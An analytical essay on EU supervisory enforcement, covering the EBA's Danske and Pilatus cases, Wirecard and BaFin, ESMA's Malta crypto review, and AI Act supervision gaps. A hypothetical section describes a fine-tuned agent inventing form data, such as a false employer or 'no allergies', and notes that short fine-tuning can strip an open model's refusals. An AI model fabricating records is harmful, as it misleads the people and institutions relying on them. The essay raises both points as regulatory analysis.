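Article 17 of the EBA's founding regulation lets it investigate a national authority that seems to have broken EU law or failed to apply it. The procedure has the following steps, according to the consolidated regulation published by the European Union and the EBA's *Decision of the European Banking Authority adopting Rules of Procedure for Investigation* (2016):

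1. A national authority, an EU institution or the EBA's own stakeholder group requests an investigation, or the EBA starts one on its own initiative.
2. The EBA's chairperson makes preliminary enquiries and decides whether to open a formal investigation.
3. A panel of the chairperson and six board members with no links to the authority studies the staff's report and hears the authority. It then closes the case or proposes a recommendation.
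4. The full board votes on the proposal. The EBA has two months from the opening of the investigation to issue a recommendation, and the authority then has ten working days to reply.
5. If the authority has not complied within a month, the Commission may issue a formal opinion requiring it to act.
6. If the authority still does nothing, the EBA may, under certain conditions, give orders to the bank itself.

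The Commission's representative on the EBA's board has no vote. The EBA can take the last step, bypassing a national supervisor, only where EU rules apply to banks directly. In 2018 the money-laundering rules were almost entirely in directives, which each country has to turn into national law, so the EBA could not realistically have threatened to take that step.

### Pilatus Bank, July 2018

The EBA first found a breach of the money-laundering rules in a case about Pilatus Bank in Malta. In October 2017 the Commission asked the EBA to examine how Malta's anti-money-laundering authority, the Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit (FIAU), had supervised the bank. EBA staff visited Malta, and the chairperson opened a formal investigation on 23 May 2018, according to the EBA's *Recommendation to apply AML/CFT Directive* (2018). The FIAU disputed the accusation and described the improvements it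 had begun. The EBA issued its recommendation on 11 July, seven weeks after opening the investigation.

The FIAU replied within two weeks, describing the steps it was taking. The Commission consulted the EBA, judged these steps inadequate and issued a formal opinion with further demands. In a 2021 report, the European Court of Auditors praised the cooperation between the EBA and the Commission in this case.

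By contrast, the EBA's chairperson, Andrea Enria, closed the case on Malta's banking supervisor without a formal investigation, according to MaltaToday's *No breach of EU law by MFSA on Pilatus supervision, EBA says*. He said that EU law on banking supervision contained few obligations clear and unconditional enough to prove a breach, and that the supervisor had taken significant action against Pilatus.

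### The vote of 16 April 2019

The Commission requested an investigation of the Danish and Estonian supervisors on 21 September 2018, two days after Danske published its lawyers' report. The EBA opened one on 18 February 2019. Its panel concluded that the two authorities had breached several obligations between 2007 and 2014. Agence Europe's *Inaction of European Banking Authority in Danske Bank case under fire* reports that a leaked draft listed four breaches, including one concerning cooperation between the two authorities.

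The board rejected the draft. The EBA kept the votes secret until October 2021, when it released them after a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA's Proposal That They Broke* (2021) lists 13 authorities that voted against the finding, including Denmark's and Estonia's. Twelve abstained, and only France voted in favour.

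The EBA's *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019), a letter to the Commission, gives the majority's reasons. Members accepted that, with hindsight, supervision had failings, but some did not think these amounted to a breach of EU law. Many said that the directives' rules on supervision and cooperation were not "clear and unconditional". Some also objected to using the procedure for events that took place under older versions of the money-laundering directive. According to the minutes of the meeting, many members also thought that the two authorities had cooperated well and that the draft relied too much on information from a non-EU country, presumably Russia. Some suggested a peer review or a report on lessons learned instead.

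Critics thought the supervisors were protecting one another. Sven Giegold, a Green member of the European Parliament, called it "grotesque" that the Danes and Estonians could vote on their own case. Pervenche Berès, who had led the Parliament's work on reforming the agencies, said national authorities on the board always put the national interest first. The auditors later found written evidence that people had lobbied panel members while the panel was deliberating. The EBA had refused to show the Commission the draft before the meeting, although it had shared its draft in the Pilatus case.

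The legal objection is serious. The EBA's 2016 rules already listed the lack of a clear and unconditional obligation as a reason against opening an investigation, and Enria had used the same argument in Malta. But if vaguely worded duties cannot support a finding, the procedure will fail in most cases of poor supervision, because the law can hardly specify how sceptical a supervisor should be of a bank's answers.

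Denmark and Estonia had a conflict of interest, but their votes did not decide the outcome. Without them, the board would still have rejected the finding by 11 votes to 1. The large number of abstentions is more revealing. Supervisors may have abstained because they had doubts about the law or because they were reluctant to condemn colleagues whose support they would need in other matters, and the voting record does not show which.

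Several differences between the Pilatus and Danske cases could explain their different results. The Pilatus case concerned one authority and a newer directive, and the failings were recent enough to correct. The FIAU was also not the authority represented on the EBA's board, so members were not condemning a colleague's own organisation. Two cases are too few to say which difference mattered most.

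The vote also influenced later cases. The Commission had asked for two more money-laundering investigations, and the EBA declined them after 13 and 26 months, citing the earlier decision. By 2021 the EBA had found only one breach of the money-laundering rules, the one in Malta, since it gained the power to make such findings.

### New voting rules, same board

In December 2019, the European Union adopted a reform of the three European Supervisory Authorities that addressed the conflict of interest. Article 42 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) now requires board members to declare any interest that could affect their independence and to abstain from discussing or voting on the matter concerned.

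The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Banking Authority's refusal to grant public access* (2022) concluded that the Danish, Estonian and Maltese members should not have voted even under the old rules. The EBA replied that the Commission had advised it years earlier that no member should ever lose the vote. The Ombudsman disagreed because the EBA had barred members with a personal conflict from voting since 2011, and she saw no reason to treat institutional conflicts differently. The Danish FSA had followed a stricter practice at home, where its chairman from 2016 to 2018, a former Danske executive, stayed out of its meetings on the case.

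The reform also lets the EBA request information directly from other authorities when the one under investigation does not provide enough. But national supervisors still decide whether one of them broke the law, and the European Court of Auditors thought the main weaknesses remained. Berès had wanted an executive council with independent members, but the governments refused.

### The Anti-Money Laundering Authority

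A few years later, the governments accepted independent decision-makers in a new agency that deals only with money laundering. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), based in Frankfurt, started work in July 2025 and has since taken over the EBA's anti-money-laundering tasks. A general board of national representatives adopts its draft standards and guidelines. An executive board, made up of the chair and five other full-time members, makes decisions about the firms AMLA supervises.

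AMLA is due to choose up to 40 high-risk financial firms that operate in several member states and to supervise them directly from 2028. Danske had a presence in sixteen countries in 2018, so a bank like it would be a plausible candidate. National authorities will continue to supervise all other firms. If a national authority does not act on signs of serious breaches at a firm, AMLA can ask the Commission for permission to take over temporarily. AMLA does not first have to persuade a majority of national supervisors, whereas the EBA did.

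As of December 2026, AMLA is still recruiting staff and preparing common rules and does not supervise any firm directly, so nobody can yet say whether its independent board is stricter. From July 2027 a regulation will apply money-laundering rules directly to firms, which should reduce arguments about differing national laws. But the duties of national supervisors remain largely in a directive, so the dispute over "clear and unconditional" obligations could return.

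### When a national AI authority does nothing

Suppose several people complain to their national market surveillance authority that a recruitment system rejects older applicants, and the authority never investigates, either because it lacks staff or because it wants to protect a local company. The AI Act gives other authorities and the Commission a few ways to respond, but most are weak.

The AI Board could discuss the problem and issue opinions and recommendations on its own initiative, but it cannot investigate an authority or give it orders. Its members serve three-year terms, renewable once. They need not be supervisors and may come from any public body with relevant expertise, such as a ministry. They adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, and those rules determine how it votes on other matters.

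Novelli and colleagues call officials "double-tasked" when they work for a national body and also take part in an EU network. They bring practical experience, but they may be as reluctant to criticise a colleague on the AI Board as the bank supervisors were in 2019. The Act requires the Board to safeguard its objectivity and impartiality but, unlike the EBA's regulation, does not expressly require members to act solely in the interest of the EU.

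The Act does not provide for peer review of national authorities and has no counterpart to the EBA's Article 17. Member states must report every two years on their authorities' money and staff. The Commission passes these reports to the AI Board for discussion and possible recommendations, which could at least expose an authority with almost no staff. The EU's general market-surveillance regulation, which also applies to these authorities, provides for peer reviews, but only of authorities that volunteer.

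#### The safeguard procedure

Articles 79 and 81 set out the procedure from the French credit-scoring example, in which one authority restricts a system, others can object and the Commission settles the dispute. For practices that the Act bans, authorities have 30 days instead of three months to object, and the Commission has 60 days instead of six months to decide.

The safeguard procedure can correct an authority that is too strict, but not one that is passive, because it covers only measures that an authority has taken. If the authority in the recruitment case never opens a file, there is no measure to object to and the Commission has nothing to decide.

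It can still help indirectly when companies use the same system in several countries. A neighbouring authority can evaluate the system and restrict it in its own market. Unless the Commission rejects that measure, the passive authority must restrict the system too. One active authority can therefore make up for many passive ones. This is an advantage over the Danske case, where the branch was in one country and one authority was mainly responsible for its money-laundering controls.

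This does not work if people use the system in only one country, because no other authority has a market to protect. It also does little about misuse by a particular deployer. If an employer ignores the instructions for a system that otherwise complies with the Act, restricting the product elsewhere will not help that employer's job applicants.

The general market-surveillance regulation lets an authority ask a counterpart in another country to take enforcement measures, but the counterpart can refuse on certain grounds. In banking, the EBA can then step in. Article 19 of its regulation covers disagreements over another authority's "inactivity", where the relevant banking law provides for mediation. If an authority has not made a decision that satisfies the request within two months, the authorities must notify the EBA, which can mediate and then settle the disagreement with a binding decision.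 Neither the AI Office nor the AI Board has this power over national authorities.

#### Infringement proceedings

The Commission can take a member state that does not meet its duties under the AI Act to the Court of Justice. It first sends a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and refers the case to the Court if the state still does not comply. If the state loses and ignores the judgment, the Court can impose financial penalties. The proceedings are against the state, even if the problem lies with one authority.

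The Commission may well know that the authority has been passive, because national authorities must notify it of serious incidents whether or not they have acted on them. But it would have to prove that the authority broke a legal duty. An authority must evaluate a system only if it has "sufficient reason" to suspect a risk, and a government could argue at length about whether a few complaints were sufficient.

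Even simpler cases take years. The European Court of Auditors reviewed the Commission's checks on whether three countries had fully adopted the 2015 money-laundering directive, and found that these took between 20 and 40 months, including infringement proceedings. In one country, the Commission sent its first letter in January 2018 and went to the Court of Justice in July 2020. Some officials were responsible for four to six countries each, and for some countries nobody on the team could read the national laws in their original language.

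Those officials were mainly comparing legal texts. To show that an AI authority is failing in practice, the Commission would need evidence of what complaints the authority received, what it knew about the systems and why it did not act. After the EBA's vote in 2019, Berès and Giegold asked the Commission to bring such a case against Denmark and Estonia over the four alleged breaches. The Commission's spokesman pointed to proceedings it had already opened against both countries for not fully adopting the 2015 directive, although the events at Danske's branch had happened under earlier rules.

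## Wirecard: a company split between supervisors

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, collapsed in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts probably did not exist. The authorities disagreed about what kind of company it was, and its classification determined who supervised it. In the Danske case, each supervisor at least knew which part of the bank it was responsible for.

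### A bank inside a technology company

Wirecard handled card payments for shops and online businesses, a service that requires a licence. Its subsidiary Wirecard Bank had one for Europe. Wirecard said that in many other countries it worked through partner companies with local licences. It recorded the fees that merchants paid these partners as its own revenue, and part of the money supposedly went into escrow accounts as security against losses. According to internal documents published by the Financial Times, three partners, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, accounted for more than half of Wirecard's revenue and almost all of its profit in 2016.

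BaFin supervised Wirecard Bank day to day, under the ECB's general oversight, because the bank was too small for direct ECB supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had licensed a subsidiary that issued electronic money, and other subsidiaries operated in the United States, Brazil and Asia. The parent company had no banking licence. BaFin could have supervised the whole group as a banking group only by classifying the parent as a financial holding company.

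That classification depends mainly on whether most of a group's business is financial. Enria (2020), then chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to a member of the German parliament that banks and other financial institutions must account for more than 50% of the parent's equity, assets, revenue, staff or another indicator the authority considers relevant. The choice of indicator leaves room for judgement. In 2017 BaFin classified Wirecard as a technology company, according to the law firm CBH, and from then on dealt with the parent only as a securities supervisor.

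After the collapse, it was unclear who had made this decision. Zawya reported that BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, told German lawmakers that all the institutions involved had agreed on it, including the Bundesbank and the ECB. In another letter, to a member of the European Parliament, Enria (2020) wrote that the ECB had played no part because the decision was BaFin's alone. In January 2019, however, the ECB had cited BaFin's classification when it ruled on a planned reorganisation of the group.

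Responsibility for money-laundering supervision of the parent was equally unclear. In February 2020 the district government of Lower Bavaria told BaFin that it considered itself responsible. On 22 June BaFin's head of press wrote that "Wirecard is not supervised by Bafin" and that he knew of no agency that did supervise it, according to Central Banking's *Bafin says it did not supervise scandal-hit Wirecard*. On 25 June, the day Wirecard filed for insolvency, Bavaria's interior ministry said that responsibility for money-laundering supervision was still an open question and that the state government did not think the district was responsible.

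The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private association that examined the accounts of companies listed in Germany, did look at the accounts of the whole group. It relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and could not search offices or order a forensic investigation. BaFin could step in if a company refused to cooperate or disputed the result, or if BaFin had "substantial doubts" about FREP's work.

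FREP examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts and in December 2016 found nothing wrong. Two months later a German business magazine published allegations of doubtful accounting. BaFin sent FREP the article, FREP replied that it had already considered such allegations, and BaFin took no further action. FREP did not select Wirecard's 2015, 2016 or 2017 accounts for examination. In September 2018 the company joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading shares.

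### The short-selling ban of 2019

On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times reported suspected forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore office. By 15 February the share price had fallen 40%. Some investors were selling the shares short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. BaFin suspected that these investors were manipulating the market with the journalists who wrote the press reports, and on 18 February it banned new bets against Wirecard for two months.

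EU law gave ESMA 24 hours to issue an opinion on the ban. *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2019) found the ban appropriate, necessary and proportionate. ESMA noted that the falling share price threatened orderly markets unless real information about the company had caused the fall. It was therefore crucial to know whether the reports were true, but ESMA did not try to find out. It relied on market prices and on what BaFin had told it.

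BaFin had reasons to take the reports seriously. On 28 January a whistleblower had sent it a preliminary report on the Singapore office, written by a law firm Wirecard had hired. On 15 February BaFin had asked FREP to examine the same allegations. ESMA's opinion mentions neither fact, though it notes that prosecutors had not opened an investigation against Wirecard. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two journalists and several investors.

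This is a single opinion, and ESMA could hardly have investigated a payments company in a day. But the ban had the approval of an EU body that had heard only one side. ESMA's stakeholder group later called bans on short-selling a single company's shares disputable, according to IEU Monitoring. Authorities that review a national measure under the AI Act's safeguard procedure have more time, but they too will depend heavily on the evidence the first authority sends.

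### How the money proved missing

In October 2019 the Financial Times published documents listing 34 clients whose payments Wirecard had supposedly routed through its Dubai partner. Fifteen of them told the newspaper they had never heard of the partner, and eight had gone out of business at the time. Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and FREP decided to wait for KPMG's results before finishing its own examination.

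KPMG asked for bank statements from the trustees who managed the escrow accounts, but Wirecard could not produce them. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not establish whether the revenue from the partners existed. Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of falsified accounts. In June the company's auditor, EY, which had approved the accounts for 2016, 2017 and 2018, asked the banks supposedly holding the money and learned that the balance confirmations were forged. This simple check by the auditor, rather than any action by a supervisor, finally exposed the fraud.

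Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, is on trial in Munich with two co-defendants. He says he was a victim of the fraud, but in September 2026 the judges called this claim unfounded, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). The verdict is due on 14 January 2027, as Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports.

### ESMA's review of BaFin and FREP

On the day of the insolvency, the Commission asked ESMA to examine how the German authorities had responded. ESMA used a new tool, the fast-track peer review, which can cover a single country and a single case. A committee of ESMA staff and experts from national authorities questioned BaFin and FREP in writing and by video. The committee studied only the supervision of financial reporting from January 2015 to August 2020, so the review did not cover the short-selling ban or ESMA's own opinion on it. Giegold (2020), in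 *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin*, criticised the review's framework as narrow.

ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found that BaFin and FREP both had enough skilled staff for their tasks. The EBA's 2011 stress test, by contrast, was understaffed. BaFin nevertheless argued in its reply that it had to rely on FREP's review of the press because its own budget for examining companies' accounts was much smaller.

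ESMA rated FREP well on independence but said BaFin only partially met expectations. BaFin reported to the finance ministry often and in detail about Wirecard, in some cases before taking action. The committee saw no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced a decision, but it saw a risk of this. Some members of BaFin's market-abuse team had also traded in Wirecard securities, and BaFin did not know which shares its employees owned.

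Cooperation drew more extensive criticism. BaFin and FREP had different ideas of what each should do about suspected fraud. BaFin could take over an examination if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, but knew too little about that work to judge it. In May 2020, after KPMG had failed to verify the revenue, BaFin twice concluded that it had no such doubts. Confidentiality rules also stopped it from giving FREP the law firm's report from Singapore without the whistleblower's consent. Even within BaFin, the team responsible for company accounts did not know about some of the press allegations.

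BaFin rejected several of these findings. It said that the law did not let it supervise FREP or intervene in its procedures, and that FREP's written assurance in 2017 had left it without the specific evidence it needed to request another examination. It also said that press coverage of Wirecard had been more mixed than the review suggested. FREP replied that under EU rules its examinations were meant to find errors, not fraud by a company's management. Both accused the committee of judging with hindsight.

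The replies are partly convincing, because the law gave both bodies weak powers against a company that lied. But BaFin's defence also confirms the problem with dividing the work. BaFin relied on FREP's judgement and could not check it, while FREP relied on documents from Wirecard.

ESMA's board of national supervisors adopted the peer review report less than five months after the insolvency. The year before, the EBA's board had rejected a finding that the Danish and Estonian supervisors had broken the law. Supervisors may accept criticism of a colleague more easily in a peer review, which ends in ratings and recommendations, than in a formal legal finding.

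### Germany's reform of 2021

The German parliament abolished the two-tier system. Since January 2022 BaFin alone has examined companies' accounts, and it can search premises, seize evidence and question executives and auditors. BaFin's *After Wirecard* (2021) describes further changes, including direct powers over companies to which banks have outsourced important functions. New teams study unusually complex or innovative businesses, and a task force can carry out forensic audits at short notice. The law also bans BaFin's staff from most private share trading.

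In July 2024 ESMA found that Germany had substantially strengthened the system (IEU Monitoring, 2024). ESMA still wanted BaFin to be more independent of the finance ministry, and it wanted stricter rules on disclosing employees' trades, Börsen-Zeitung's *ESMA assesses BaFin reform* reports.

The reform made one authority responsible for checking company accounts, but a German law could not create joint supervision of a group with businesses on several continents. Two studies for the European Parliament disagreed about what the EU should do. In *What are the Wider Supervisory Implications of the Wirecard Case?*, Barba Navaretti, Calzolari and Pozzolo found that nobody had overseen all of Wirecard's activities, but they preferred better coordination between national authorities to a new EU agency. The other study recommended a single European supervisor for capital markets, according to Agence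 Europe's *European Parliament study on implications of Wirecard scandal*. A single supervisor would have removed the disputes over responsibility, but it might also have accepted the forged documents.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

Under the AI Act, too, which authority supervises a company depends on how the law classifies the company and its product. That classification can change when one company modifies another's product.

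Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, in the AI Act's sense (European Commission, 2025). According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the guidelines treat a change as significant, as a rule of thumb, if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

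If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others, according to the law firm Freshfields. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, which still gave the one-third test in April 2026, says companies that modify models become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The threshold for modifying a model is high. Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 model, for example, took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train, so its threshold is about 2 × 10^24. A start-up that fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular purpose) on one billion tokens uses about 4 × 10^20 operations, or one five-thousandth of the threshold.

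The high threshold spares thousands of small companies from duties meant for model developers. But computation is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, since even a short training run can remove an open model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The AI Office could argue that such a change is significant despite the small amount of computation, but only if it learns of the change.

The amount of computation does not matter for high-risk systems. Under Article 25, a bank can become the provider without training anything, by rebranding such a system or giving another system a high-risk purpose. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system.

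### A start-up's agent at a bank and a hospital

Suppose the start-up sells its fine-tuned model as an agent, a program that reads documents, fills in forms and sends messages on its own. It markets the agent as a general office assistant, and its contract prohibits high-risk uses. A bank ignores the prohibition and has the agent assess loan applicants. A hospital uses it to answer patients' messages and book appointments. Once the high-risk rules apply, the responsibilities would be as follows.

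| Company | Role under the AI Act | Authority | What the authority supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the open model | Provider of the model | AI Office | The original model |
| Start-up | Provider of a system that is not high-risk | National market surveillance authority | The agent as an office assistant |
| Bank | Provider of a high-risk system, under Article 25 | National financial supervisor | The agent as a credit-scoring system |
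| Hospital | Deployer of a system that is not high-risk | National market surveillance authority | The agent's use for appointments |

If the hospital later had the agent rank emergency patients by urgency, the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system. Depending on its exact purpose, the system might also be a medical device, which could bring in another authority.

Now suppose fine-tuning has taught the model to fill empty form fields with plausible guesses. At the bank, the agent invents an applicant's employer. At the hospital, it enters "no allergies" for a patient who never answered the question. Each error looks like a clerical slip. The AI Office would not find the cause in the original model, because fine-tuning introduced it. The financial supervisor could find it in the loan system, but the start-up might not have to hand over its documentation because it had prohibited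 such uses. The hospital's booking system is not high-risk, so the Act's duty to report serious incidents does not apply to it.

No authority would routinely examine the fine-tuned model, although the model causes both errors. The start-up's national authority could evaluate the agent together with the AI Office, but only if it had sufficient reason to suspect a breach. That would probably require someone to connect a complaint about a loan with a mistake in a hospital. Unlike Wirecard, the start-up is not deceiving anyone, so a few questions from an authority might be enough to find the fault.

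### The "same undertaking" rule

The legislators closed part of this gap in 2026 by extending the AI Office's exclusive competence to providers that belong to the same undertaking, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law. An AI company therefore cannot avoid the AI Office by developing its model in one subsidiary and its agent in another. The rule probably covers many of the most widely used AI products, since companies such as OpenAI and Google build their assistants on their own models.

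The rule does not cover an independent start-up that uses another company's open model. If the model's developer bought the start-up, the AI Office would become responsible for the agent, but the financial supervisor would remain responsible for the bank's loan system. A technology group that owns a bank, as Wirecard did, could therefore still answer to both authorities.

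## Crypto licences in Malta and the tools for consistent supervision

Authorities disagreed about who was responsible for Wirecard. The responsible authority for a crypto firm is clear, but the firm can choose it. Since January 2025, a company that trades or stores crypto-assets for customers in the EU has needed a licence under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), although firms already in business could continue without one for a transitional period that ended in mid-2026 at the latest. One national authority grants the licence, and the firm can then serve customers in every member state.

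An authority that grants licences easily may attract business to its country, while most of the customers at risk live elsewhere. The EU tries to prevent this through supervisory convergence, which means getting national authorities to apply the same rules in the same way. In 2025 ESMA used one of its convergence tools, a peer review, to examine a crypto licence that Malta had granted. Within months, three other national authorities argued that such tools were not enough.

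### What each tool can require

The mildest tool is the published question and answer. A firm or an authority asks how a rule applies to a particular situation, and ESMA publishes a reply, or the Commission does if the question requires interpreting EU law. For example, some crypto platforms outside the EU reach European customers through a licensed European broker that passes on their orders. ESMA studied this practice and adopted an answer on order books that a European firm shares with a platform outside the EU. The answers are not binding, but a firm that ignores them takes a risk, because the officials deciding on its licence have probably read them. The law firm WH Partners, in *Demystifying ESMA's latest MiCA Q&As*, thinks two of the answers go beyond clarification and show how the authorities intend to apply the law.

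A supervisory briefing is advice to supervisors, for instance on what to check in an application. In December 2024, ESMA's board agreed to coordinate crypto licensing through a briefing and discussions of applications in a committee of national officials, according to CryptoRank's *EU regulator flags Malta's MiCA license*. The national authority still decided on each application.

Guidelines put more pressure on authorities, which must "comply or explain". When ESMA issued guidelines on the competence of crypto firms' staff, authorities had two months to report whether they complied or intended to, according to Mondaq's *ESMA sharpens MiCA implementation*. ESMA publishes any refusal, but an authority can report that it complies and then apply the guidelines carelessly.

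In a peer review, a committee examines what a supervisory authority actually did, as in ESMA's review of BaFin after Wirecard. The committee rates the authority and makes recommendations, and ESMA later checks whether they have been followed. The authority has to cooperate with the review but can reject its conclusions, as BaFin did with some of them.

A college of supervisors brings together the home and host authorities of a cross-border firm. In banking, its members share information and try to agree on how much capital the group and its subsidiaries need. MiCA provides colleges for issuers of the most important stablecoins (crypto-assets designed to keep a steady value), but not for trading platforms or brokers. If a platform or broker has at least 15 million active users in the EU, its home authority must report on it to ESMA's board once a year.

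Only mediation and the procedure for breaches of EU law can lead to a decision that binds an authority. National supervisors hold the votes on both and have rarely wanted to use either against another supervisor. The tools that officials use regularly therefore leave the decision with the authority whose work is in doubt.

### A licence from Malta

ESMA's board launched the review of Malta in April 2025, and on 10 July ESMA published an executive summary that does not name the crypto firm. Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* explains that the review covered how the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had licensed the firm and supervised it in its first months.

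The review committee found that "several material issues remained unresolved at the time of the authorisation". *ESMA Peer Review Finds Malta's MFSA Rushed Crypto Firm Authorisation Under MiCA* (Low, 2025) reports that the MFSA had not adequately assessed the firm's plans for growth, its conflicts of interest, its governance, or the risks in its computer systems and in how it stored customers' assets. The firm had also not finished correcting problems from earlier enforcement cases, and other cases were still pending. The committee asked why the MFSA had not made the firm fix the main deficiencies before the licence took effect.

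The MFSA had the most influence before it granted the licence, because an applicant wants to start business and will usually accept conditions. Once a firm has a licence, the authority has to justify each restriction, and customers in other countries may already have money with the firm. The committee accepted that no licence can be free of risk, but it thought the MFSA could not reasonably leave these issues for later.

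The MFSA had enough staff and knowledge. It fully met expectations for its resources, and the committee praised it for recruiting crypto specialists. It largely met expectations for its supervision after the licence, but only partially met them for the authorisation itself. Like BaFin, it had capable people but had not used its powers fully enough.

The MFSA welcomed the review as confirmation that it was "largely meeting expectations" overall, which is a fair average of the three ratings. It also pointed to Malta's seven years of experience with crypto rules. But the lowest rating was for the authorisation, the step on which the 26 other member states depend most.

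ESMA addressed many of its recommendations to all national authorities, advising them to consider how fast an applicant expects to grow, how much it relies on other companies in its group, and whether it could block malicious transactions after a hack. Malta said it was putting the recommendations into practice. The review took only about three months, and it may have made other authorities more careful while they were deciding on hundreds of applications. However, ESMA could not use the review to suspend the firm's licence or passport.

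The review examined one licence, so it does not show that Malta was more lenient than other countries. ESMA had not looked at French or Austrian licences in the same way.

### Three authorities ask for a European supervisor

In September 2025 the securities supervisors of France (AMF), Austria (FMA) and Italy (Consob) called for ESMA to license and supervise the largest crypto firms directly. Their paper, *European crypto-asset markets' framework*, argues that convergence between national authorities "quickly reaches its limits". After less than a year of MiCA, they saw significant differences between countries and high coordination costs.

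The three authorities also argued that crypto is unusually easy to supervise from one place. Customers reach the platforms online, and the ten largest platforms handle 90% of crypto trading. A European supervisor could therefore cover most of the market by overseeing a small number of firms. They cited the ECB's supervision of large banks and the EBA's powers over issuers of significant stablecoins as models.

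Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, who chaired the AMF, said that crypto platforms were "doing their regulatory shopping all over Europe", looking for a weak link, according to The Express Tribune (2025). She gave no examples. She said France might refuse to accept another country's licence, though she compared this to an "atomic weapon" and thought it legally very complex.

MiCA gives a host authority some protection. If it has good grounds to suspect a firm of breaking the rules, it must first notify the home authority and ESMA, and it can act itself if the problem continues. FMA's *The French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities call for a stronger European framework* warns that host authorities could be forced to use such precautionary measures if the EU does not reform supervision. If several did, a licence would no longer give a firm access to the whole single market, an outcome de Larosière's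 group also feared in 2009.

Malta's authority opposed central supervision, arguing that it would add a layer of bureaucracy just when the EU was trying to become more competitive. Both sides also had a national interest in the outcome. Malta had attracted crypto firms and did not want to lose them, while the larger countries had many of the customers but few ways to influence the firms' home supervisors.

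### The Commission's proposal and the governments' reply

On 4 December 2025 the European Commission (2025) went further than the three authorities had asked. It proposed that ESMA supervise all crypto-asset service providers, large and small. ESMA would also take over supervision of three kinds of significant market infrastructure: trading venues, central counterparties (which stand between buyer and seller in case one of them cannot pay) and central securities depositories (which record who owns shares and bonds).

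The proposal would change 19 EU laws. *Much more than an omnibus* (Lannoo, 2026) reports that ESMA would need about 400 more staff by 2030, roughly doubling its present number, and could charge the firms fees. It would also get a full-time executive board like the Anti-Money Laundering Authority's.

The Commission also wanted stronger tools for making supervision consistent across the firms that stay with national supervisors. ESMA could require a national authority to seek its opinion and to correct serious shortcomings, according to Bird & Bird's *European Commission introduces Market Integration and Supervision Package*. It could also suspend a firm's right to do business across borders if the firm had seriously broken EU law. With these powers, ESMA could have done more in Malta than make recommendations, even without supervising the firm.

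In *Questions and answers on the market integration package*, the Commission argued that ESMA's existing tools were too weak and let national differences persist. It added that national supervisors may overlook risks that arise in a firm's business abroad. Lannoo welcomes the package but asks why officials did not remove several of the barriers earlier by enforcing existing rules more strictly. He also warns against pushing the comparison with the ECB too far, because banks in different countries do broadly similar business, whereas markets for company shares and private debt depend heavily on national law and local knowledge. This objection is stronger for a small stock exchange than for a crypto platform that offers the same app in every country.

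National finance ministers agreed on the main elements of their position on 9 October 2026 and cut the proposal back. Only the most significant cross-border crypto firms would move to ESMA supervision immediately, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, puts their number at ten to fifteen. The narrower plan is close to what France, Austria and Italy had originally asked for.

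The ministers accepted an executive board, but the board of national supervisors could pause most of its decisions on individual firms. Mulder, a public affairs consultant who favours more integration, likens this to giving each country a handbrake. The pause could protect firms from a hasty decision, but it could also bring back the problem of the Danske vote, in which supervisors judged matters that affected their colleagues.

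Germany pushed for an exemption that would keep Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, under BaFin's supervision. Thiruchelvam (2026), in *Council plans take Aquis, BME out of Esma oversight*, reported that this would exempt three other operators too. Belgium abstained because of Euroclear, a Brussels depository that holds about €200 billion of frozen Russian reserves. The Belgian government fears that its taxpayers might have to pay if the owners ever recover the money, and it wants to keep supervising Euroclear as long as it bears that risk.

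Fund managers campaigned against central supervision of their industry. In June 2026, draft reports in the European Parliament proposed that ESMA directly supervise significant asset management groups (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026). EFAMA, the industry's European association, called this unwarranted and a major distraction in *Latest Parliament report takes the Market Integration and Supervision Package in the wrong direction* (2026).

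The Parliament's economic committee then chose a milder solution for fund managers, a college of supervisors led by ESMA. The committee adopted its position by 38 votes to 8, The Brussels Times reported on 8 December in *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026). It wants ESMA to supervise all central counterparties and securities depositories, but only significant crypto firms. Parliament and governments still have to negotiate the final law. Since neither side now supports moving every crypto firm to ESMA, authorities such as Malta's will probably keep licensing the smaller ones.

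### Credit rating agencies since 2011

ESMA has long supervised credit rating agencies directly. These agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay, and before 2008 they gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later lost much of their value. De Larosière's group recommended a single European supervisor for the agencies. ESMA took on that role in July 2011, when national authorities had only just begun to register them.

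Transferring supervision of credit rating agencies to the EU level was easier than the transfer for crypto, because the national authorities had not yet built up large teams and three groups, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, had most of the market. There is only one supervisor, so agencies that register in the EU cannot pick a lenient one. They fund it through fees.

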